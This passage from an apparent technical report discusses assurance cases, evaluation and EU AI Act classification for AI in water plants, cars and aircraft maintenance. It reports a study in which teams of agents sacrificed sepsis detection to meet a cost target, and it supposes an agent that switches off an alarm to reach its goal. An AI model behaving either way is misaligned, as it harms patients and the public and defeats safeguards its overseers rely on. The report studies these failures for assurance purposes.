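Regime B depends much more on the model. The company might let the model summarise inspection records and accept only summaries that score above a threshold. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 accepted summaries without an error to show that at most 1 percent of accepted summaries are wrong. If 60 percent of summaries pass the threshold, it would have to generate about 500 to get those 300, and repeat the test for each new version of the model.

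Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-written program for the spar's geometry passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the simulation's mesh was fine enough, so those criteria went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. It is encouraging that favourable numbers alone were not enough for a pass, though this was a single study led by the framework's own author. Tan makes no claim about the workflow as a whole, since a correct check can receive wrong values from an earlier step.

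### Advice in a control room

No proof checker can determine whether advice about an alarm is good. Under Tan's framework, the adviser belongs in regime C, which guarantees only that an authorised operator made and recorded the decision. The company needs a separate argument that the decisions will be safe.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer templates for such arguments, which they call safety cases (assurance cases in this report). A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. They distinguish three types of claim (assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based), five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The types may overlap because they are meant to help people build cases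 rather than to classify finished ones.

For the adviser, the main claim might be that operators at this plant handle alarms at least as safely with it as without it. The company could divide this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The adviser identifies the right cause in 95 percent of alarm sequences | Tests on recorded alarms whose cause engineers later established |
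| The adviser never displays a recommended chlorine dose above the plant's limit | Verification of a conventional filter that blocks such recommendations |
| The adviser can recognise a situation that the plant's procedures don't cover | Simulated emergencies that engineers designed to fall outside the procedures |
| Operators notice when the advice is wrong | A simulator study with deliberate errors |

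The main claim needs a comparative argument, because experts may disagree about the best response to an alarm. Lee and colleagues include a pattern for this problem, in which developers estimate how much a system raises or lowers risk compared with current practice. They also point out that many of the human and automated systems used as baselines never had formal certification. "No worse than before" is therefore a weak assurance if the old practice was poor, and it can also be hard to show. For example, if operators make serious mistakes in 10 of 200 simulated emergencies without the adviser and 8 of 200 with it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

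Even a good safety case may become invalid when the system changes. Lee and colleagues note that the makers of proprietary language models can update them outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot freeze the configuration it tested. The behaviour also varies with the prompt and with the scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model. An engineer who rewrites the adviser's standing instructions may invalidate the alarm tests without changing any of the model's weights. Classifying networks as frozen or adaptive does not account for either kind of change.

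Lee and colleagues propose versioning the safety case and updating it with results from testing and monitoring. Their worked example is a system for evaluating government tenders, where there is usually time to reconsider a bad recommendation. An operator facing a chlorine leak may have only a minute to respond, so the company would have to test each update before it reached the control room.

### An agent with tools

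Tests of single answers are not enough for the agent. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models by their outputs but agents by whole trajectories, including plans, tool use and recovery from errors. An agent might reach the right chlorine level after switching off an alarm that was in its way. A test of the final level would count this as a success.

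Small error rates also add up over the many steps of an agent's run. If each of 20 steps is correct 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 18 percent of runs contain at least one mistake. Some mistakes are harmless and the agent may correct others, so measuring how often the result is dangerous requires testing complete runs.

Raza and colleagues score every system on the same eight dimensions, such as robustness and safety, and add tests for its particular use. They test the deployed system, with its prompts, tools and safeguards. An agent gets the lowest safety score if at least 20 percent of its actions are unsafe. That limit is far too lenient for a water plant, where an agent that adjusts doses 24 times a day would make about nine unsafe adjustments a year even if only one in a thousand were unsafe. The framework leaves out real-time control, however, because suitable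 tests are not mature enough.

The company can reuse some of its evidence when it gives the model a new task or when the model changes:

| Evidence | Same model, new task | New model, same task |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | Reusable wherever the checker applies | Reusable |
| The specification captures what the plant needs | Write and review a new specification | Reusable |
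| The model maker's general tests | Useful as background | Repeat |
| Accuracy on this plant's alarms | Of little use | Repeat |
| Operators notice wrong advice | Repeat | Repeat if the errors may be different |
| Complete runs with the agent's tools | Repeat, even if only the tools or permissions change | Repeat |
| Conventional software keeps the chlorine dose within limits | Reusable if the new task has the same limits | Reusable |

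Changing the model invalidates most evidence about its behaviour, but not the evidence about the system's conventional parts. A company that expects frequent model updates therefore has good reason to base as much of its safety case as possible on the conventional parts.

### From one agent to a team

The company might later replace its single agent with a team of agents that all run on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether safe behaviour carries over from a single agent to such a team. They compared a single agent with a team of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models in turn. In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not message each other.

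In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to work with. The program then made decisions about 100 more patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

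The researchers set the costs so that the agents could not meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 patients, half the number who had sepsis. Treating 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' average safety score was, with about 30 runs for a typical combination of model and set-up. For the sepsis task, the score is the share of cases caught. For the second task, recommending 50 news articles, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

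| Model | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12–17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12–17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12–17 |

A gap of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted the gap on a task from the model's capability or from its result on a different task.

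Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, tested the whole program less often, and were less likely to fix harm when they found it. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but only 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

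This is good but not conclusive evidence of the cause. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, and the AI model that identified them in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its findings with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one programmer had the responsibility and authority to fix any safety problem. This brought teams back to the single agent's range on the sepsis task but left one model 8 points short on the news task.

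The study covers only Claude models, and its forced conflict between goals probably makes the gaps larger than they would be in ordinary work. But a water plant also has to balance safety against cost. Approval of a single dosing agent should not extend to a team of agents without new tests, even though the application and the weights are the same.

### High-risk uses and general-purpose models in EU law

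The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception does not apply if the system profiles people. The listed uses include hiring and credit scoring. According to *Critical Infrastructure and safety components*, a page from the Austrian regulator RTR, they also include safety components in the management and operation of the water supply.

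The water company's three uses would probably get three different answers:

- The pump code is ordinary software by the time it runs, so the model that drafted it is probably not a safety component of the plant.
- The dosing agent probably is one, because a wrong dose could harm people.
- The adviser is disputable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system meant solely to assist users has no safety function. But its definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure endangers health, and wrong advice about chlorine might do that.

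The company could not settle whether its system is high-risk by citing the operator's role. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under draft guidelines from the Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Under EASA's approach, by contrast, the person's role largely determines the level. The draft also makes the provider's intended purpose central to the classification. But Freshfields, another law firm, notes that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The instructions, advertising and technical documents must also describe the intended use.

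Makers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. At the end of 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A water company preparing now therefore has a better idea of its system's likely class than of the evidence it will need.

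The duties on model makers will not produce most of that evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, for example, that makers that follow the code must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring systemic risks. That may make the model safer for everyone, but it provides no evidence about alarms at a particular plant.

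The amendment also added a classification by technology, with separate codes for generative AI and for emerging technologies such as agents. The codes specify which kinds of system an outside assessor is competent to examine, since someone qualified to assess an image classifier may not be qualified to assess an agent. They don't change what the developer has to show.

### Capability, autonomy or use

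One response to general-purpose models is to classify them by capability or autonomy instead of by application. A list of uses can never be complete for a model with thousands of them. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, so nobody can list its uses in advance. Some dangers are also present in every application. A model's ability to break into computer networks matters whether the model is classified under "maintenance" or "customer service". Evaluators can test each version for such abilities once, which benefits every customer.

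However, a company can't judge how much evidence a system needs from its capability or autonomy. If no person reads the pump code before it goes into use, a scale of autonomy would rank that process above the adviser, which leaves every decision to an operator. Yet the company has much stronger evidence about the code. Tan therefore refuses to put the five regimes on a single scale. Capability didn't predict the results of Srinivasan and colleagues either, since their most capable model had both the largest and the smallest gap.

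Defenders of application classes can reply that nobody deploys a general-purpose model for every purpose. A company might deploy one as an alarm adviser at a single plant, and an assessor can then ask what happens if the advice is wrong, who would notice, and how accurate it has to be. The answers depend on the use, so the use seems the better starting point for assessment, with tests of the model's capabilities as part of the evidence.

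Classification by application works only as long as the system keeps to its stated use. Operators who find the alarm adviser helpful may start asking it how to isolate electrical equipment, a use nobody tested. The company can restrict the adviser to approved topics and check the logs. For the agent, it can use conventional software to limit the dose and block every other command to the plant. If the agent instead has a password for the whole control network, an assessor can tell little from its stated purpose about what it might do, and should classify it by the most harmful action its permissions allow.

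## Two systems placed in the different schemes

The schemes are easiest to compare when applied to the same systems. One example is emergency braking in a car. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a frozen network, which finds pedestrians and estimates their distance. Conventional software brakes if a collision is close. The driver does all the normal driving and can override the system by pressing the accelerator.

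A contrasting example is software that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft engine. After each flight, a frozen network on the ground reads the recorded temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds and estimates how many more flights the engine can make before it needs an overhaul. A maintenance planner sees the estimate and decides when to remove the engine. The airline keeps its fixed inspection schedule.

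### The classes side by side

An asterisk marks a class that applies only by analogy, because the scheme's writers had another sector in mind.

| Scheme | Emergency braking | Engine-life estimator | Evidence it calls for | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or adaptive (NASA guidance, 2002) | Frozen* | Frozen | Tests before service over the full range of inputs | What counts as a correct output for a camera image |
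| Four uses of deep networks (Seshia and colleagues) | Perception | Open-loop decision, roughly | Braking: a safe-distance requirement for the whole car. Estimator: partial requirements, such as monotonicity | How accurate either network must be |
| Complexity and criticality (Cofer) | Complex and critical* | Low criticality, complexity disputable | Braking: no adequate set yet. Estimator: mostly black-box tests | How many inputs make a network complex |
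| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A1, class II or III | C or D*, probably class II | Level D: existing standards. A1 and C: an "appropriate set of requirements" for class II, nothing adequate for class III | Which requirements are appropriate |
| Aircraft capabilities (Schweiger and colleagues) | Partial task automation* | Pre-trained predictive maintenance | Braking: full certification. Estimator: none for safety | Whether planners come to rely on the estimate |
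| EASA's levels | 2A* | 1A | Objectives that depend on the AI level and the assurance level | The assurance level, which needs its own hazard analysis |
| US radiology types | None, because no type acts by itself* | Diagnosis* | Estimator: its accuracy alone, and whether planners decide better with it | How much better |
| EU AI Act | Probably a safety component, but vehicle law sets the requirements | Disputable | The high-risk requirements, where they apply | Whether a maintenance tool is a safety component |

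Some of these entries are debatable. The estimator is only roughly open-loop, because its estimates affect when the engine is overhauled, which changes later readings. That loop takes months, so it does not have the stability problems of a flight controller. As with the hydrogen forecaster, level C fits better than D if planners trust the estimate enough to delay work.

The radiology types are the least similar to either system, but the analogy suggests a useful test, modelled on a reader study. Researchers could give planners the records of engines whose condition was later established by mechanics, and compare the planners' decisions with and without the estimate.

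### Where the schemes agree and differ

Nearly all the classes depend on the system's purpose and how much harm a failure could do. Suppose the airline dropped its fixed inspections and flew each engine until its estimated life ran out. The network's weights would be the same, but a wrong estimate could now lead to an engine failure in flight. The estimator would no longer have low criticality, level D would no longer be possible, and "no safety effect" would be false. Only the NASA label would certainly stay the same, because it doesn't depend on the system's use or the consequences of failure.

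The schemes differ in what else they take into account. The four uses and the radiology types depend on what the software produces. NASA's distinction depends on whether the network changes in service, and EASA's levels depend on who decides and who can intervene. The technology classes in TR 5469 depend on whether adequate methods exist.

Because of these differences, two systems that do the same job can share a class in some schemes but not in others. Suppose another car has a braking system with a small frozen network that takes only two inputs from a radar, the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed. Both braking systems are A1 in TR 5469 and, by analogy, 2A on EASA's scale. On Cofer's grid both are critical, but the camera network is complex and the radar network is simple. The radar network suits dense testing because it has only two inputs. Testing every distance from 0 to 100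 metres in steps of 10 centimetres with every closing speed from 0 to 50 metres per second in steps of 0.1 would take 501,501 tests, though these would not detect errors in the radar itself.

The camera network and the engine-life estimator are the reverse case. They share the label "frozen" and differ in almost every other row.

### How reliably people assign classes

A class is of little use to a regulator if it depends on who assigns it. Researchers can study this problem under the EU AI Act, because companies have to work out for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the German initiative appliedAI applied drafts of the law to 106 AI systems from ordinary company departments. It classified 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. It could not settle the other 42, so the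 high-risk share could be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent.

Some of the doubts apply to the two systems above. Predictive maintenance software is often not part of the machine it monitors, so it is unclear whether it can be a safety component of that machine. It was also unclear whether AI in a safety-critical function still counts as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm. One unsettled case was a camera system that finds damage on passing freight wagons. Undetected damage can be dangerous, but the system only reports to a maintenance team's dashboard.

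Because appliedAI made the classifications itself, the 40 percent of unsettled cases does not measure disagreement. Some of the uncertainty came from thin descriptions rather than from the law, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*. Based on its discussions with European institutions, appliedAI expected that most of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk.

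*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study published by the appliedAI Institute in 2026, applied the final law to the product uses offered by 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the class of each use, and two people reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the startups, or 11 percent. The nearly fourfold drop from the study of the draft law doesn't measure how much clearer the final law is, because the systems were different and the reviewers settled disagreements by choosing the most reasonable class. Predictive maintenance remained difficult to classify. The study suggests it may be lower-risk for factory machines but high-risk for wind turbines, which are critical infrastructure.

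The models' vote matched the final class for 501 of the 559 startups that received one. In 49 of the 58 mismatches, the models had labelled a low-risk startup high-risk. The 90 percent match rate probably overstates how well the models did, because the reviewers saw the proposed class before deciding whether to accept it.

Neither study shows whether people working independently choose the same class. Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* with 16 people from AI-related fields, seven of whom had a legal background. Each person classified four systems using the draft law and four others using a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a class. Half of the systems were obvious cases that the draft covered, such as a spam filter. Earlier researchers had described the others as difficult.

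The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If two ratings of the same system differ 30 percent of the time, and chance alone would make them differ 50 percent of the time, *α* is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. By convention, a value above 0.8 is satisfactory, and one between 0.67 and 0.8 supports only tentative conclusions.

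| | Obvious systems | Difficult systems |
|---|---|---|
| Draft law only | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| With the decision tree | 0.44 | 0.09 |

All four values are far too low to support even tentative conclusions. On the obvious systems, the tree raised the share of correct answers from 66 to 72 percent, a gain of only two answers out of 32. On the difficult ones, it lowered agreement almost to chance level.

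One difficult case was a device that detects a lorry driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some participants considered it prohibited because it distorts human behaviour, while others considered it high-risk but acceptable because it benefits drivers and employers. Both groups had the same chart, but its questions still required a judgement about harm. The low overall agreement is more informative than the changes the tree produced, which could be due to chance because each system had only eight ratings under each condition.

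In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied employees of a large industrial company who used a web tool based on the final AI Act. They watched 11 employees classify their own AI systems, then logged how another 67 used the tool alone. The term "safety component" caused particular trouble, partly because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition could choose the wrong class without noticing. Some participants also answered questions about prohibited uses by imagining how someone might misuse the system, instead of considering its intended use.

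In the observed group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool by themselves. In the larger group, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law requires an outside assessment, which can involve any of 20 laws. The study did not measure correctness, so those who reported no difficulty may still have chosen the wrong class.

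Automated checkers have not solved the problem. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools and ran six standard cases through eight of them, which produced 48 reports. The results were inconsistent and could not be reproduced. Many reports gave a risk label without first establishing the user's legal role or what the tool was assessing. The paper concludes that the tools are suitable only for early orientation.

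This evidence comes from a law, and engineers might agree more often about engineering classes. They would have design documents instead of a one-paragraph description, and some labels are easy to check, such as whether a network's weights are frozen. But choosing between levels A1, C and D requires much the same judgement as deciding whether something is a safety component.

The hazard analysis used to assign criticality is not fully reliable either. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, describe problems with its validity and reliability in the car, aviation and process industries. Repeating Hanif and colleagues' experiment with safety engineers and the usage levels of TR 5469 would be fairly cheap and would give a more relevant result than any of the figures above.

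### An assurance case for each system

A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring an assurance case for each system rather than for each class. Carmakers already know this approach, because ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, requires a safety case (Zhang and Li, 2019, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*).

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, extends this approach to learned components. It has six stages, which would look like this for the braking system:

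1. **Scope.** The developers describe the car, its operating conditions and the network's role. They also identify the safety requirements that the hazard analysis places on the network.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable requirements for the network's performance and robustness, such as how soon it must detect a pedestrian at dusk.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain, collect them, and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
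4. **Learning.** They train the network, compare candidates on internal test data and justify their choices.
5. **Verification.** They check the chosen network against its requirements, using data that played no part in its development.
6. **Deployment.** They install the network in the car, test the whole system, and monitor whether the assumptions behind the earlier stages still hold.

Each stage has an argument template that developers complete and support with evidence. They return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. For example, they might go back and collect more images if the system performs poorly at dusk.

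The requirements stage includes calculating how quickly the network must recognise a pedestrian. Suppose the car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 14² ÷ (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. If the brakes take half a second to act, the car covers another 7 metres first. To stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian, it must apply the brakes 23 metres away. If the network can first recognise pedestrians at 30 metres, the car travels 7 metres before it must brake. At 20 images per second, the network has ten images in which to recognise the pedestrian.

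The same six stages suit the engine-life estimator, but their content is different. A requirement might limit how far the estimate may exceed the engine's true remaining life, since an overestimate is dangerous while an underestimate mostly costs money. The data stage has a problem that the braking system does not, because airlines usually overhaul engines before they fail and the developers seldom learn how long an engine would have lasted.

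Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, expect this combination of a general method with solutions specific to each use. Their method starts with a claim about the whole system, derives claims about the learned component, and assigns probabilities to them. They tried it on an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The main claim is that the aircraft follows the runway centreline. To do so, it must stay within a permitted distance of the line, which requires the network to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line accurately.

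To measure confidence in that accuracy, the researchers trained a separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, to predict the network's error on each image and calculate how uncertain each prediction is. In the simulated conditions it was trained on, 68 percent of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of its predictions and 91 percent within two. A perfect model would give 68 and 95 percent, so the result is reasonably good. In fog and evening light, which were not in its training data, its uncertainty rose noticeably. Asaadi and colleagues conclude that neither the network nor the statistical model can be trusted in those conditions, and suggest using the rise in uncertainty as a warning in service.

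An engineer could adapt this method to the braking system by replacing distance from the centreline with distance to a pedestrian. For the engine, the statistical model would be harder to train because data on true remaining life is missing. The researchers also do not explain how to turn uncertainty about one estimate into a probability that the whole aircraft stays within its limits. The general method is therefore a sound plan for collecting evidence, but its most important step, moving from the component to the whole system, still depends on the system in question.

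Individual assurance cases also have drawbacks. A regulator who receives a thousand of them has to review a thousand arguments, and reviewers can disagree about an argument just as assessors can disagree about a class. But the reviewers' disagreement is at least about something specific, such as whether ten images are enough, rather than about what a label means.

### Reusing the braking argument on a van

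Reusable argument patterns for each class might reduce the work. AMLAS already has templates, but they are general enough to cover both a braking system and an engine-life estimator. A pattern for pedestrian braking could include specifics such as the common hazards, the stopping calculation and the weather conditions to test. Each manufacturer would then add the details of its own vehicle.

To see how much this would save, suppose the carmaker puts the same camera and network in a van. The van brakes at only 5.6 metres per second squared, and its camera is 2.2 metres above the road instead of 1.3.

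| Part of the argument | What the van's developers can do |
|---|---|
| The steps from hazard to vehicle requirement to network requirement | Reuse them |
| The list of hazards | Start from it and add new ones, such as cargo that shifts when the van brakes |
| The stopping calculation | Reuse the formula with the van's own measurements |
| Rules for labelling images and checking the labels | Reuse them |
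| Training images | Keep the useful ones and add images from the van's camera |
| Measured rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms | Measure them again |
| Proofs of robustness around test images | Repeat them on images from the van's camera |
| A monitor for unfamiliar images | Reuse the method and set its threshold with new data |

The stopping formula can be reused for the van, but the result must be recalculated. From the same speed, the van needs 17.5 metres to stop. With the same half-second delay and 2-metre margin, it must start the stopping process 26.5 metres from the pedestrian. That leaves 3.5 metres after the network can first recognise someone, enough for five images instead of ten.

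Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 30 percent of images, and the misses are independent. The chance that it misses the pedestrian in every image available in time is 0.3¹⁰ for the car, or about 1 in 170,000, and 0.3⁵ for the van, or about 1 in 400. The real chances are higher, because misses in successive images tend to occur together. Even so, a network that is good enough for the car may not be good enough for the van, even with the same weights and the same error rate per image.

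The higher camera may also change the error rate. On a flat road, a person's feet appear lower in the image when the camera is higher, just as they do when the person is closer. If the network used only the position of the feet to estimate distance, a pedestrian 30 metres from the van would seem to be about 18 metres away, and the van would brake too early. Moving a network from the van to the car would be more dangerous, because the same pedestrian would seem to be 51 metres away and the car would brake too late. A real network probably uses other cues too, such as a person's apparent size, so its errors could be smaller, but the developers would have to measure them.

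The developers might correct the problem by fine-tuning the network, which means training it further on images from the van. But fine-tuning changes the weights, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that this makes earlier proofs and validation of the network obsolete. The old results are no longer evidence about the network in the van, though they can still show the developers where to look for weaknesses.

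As with the sensors on the driverless train, adding a radar would help most if it and the camera rarely failed together. A pattern could include the claim that they rarely do, but the evidence would have to come from the van's own sensors in rain, fog and darkness. Research offered little help with this for a long time. Zhang and Li reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on testing and verifying neural networks in safety-critical control, and none focused on defences against common causes of failure.

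The pattern would therefore save the van's developers much of the analysis but little of the testing. They could save more work if the network only marked where a pedestrian's feet touch the road and conventional software used the camera's height to calculate the distance. The developers would then change one setting for the van and check the calculation by ordinary means, though they would still have to test whether the network finds the feet in images taken from the new height.
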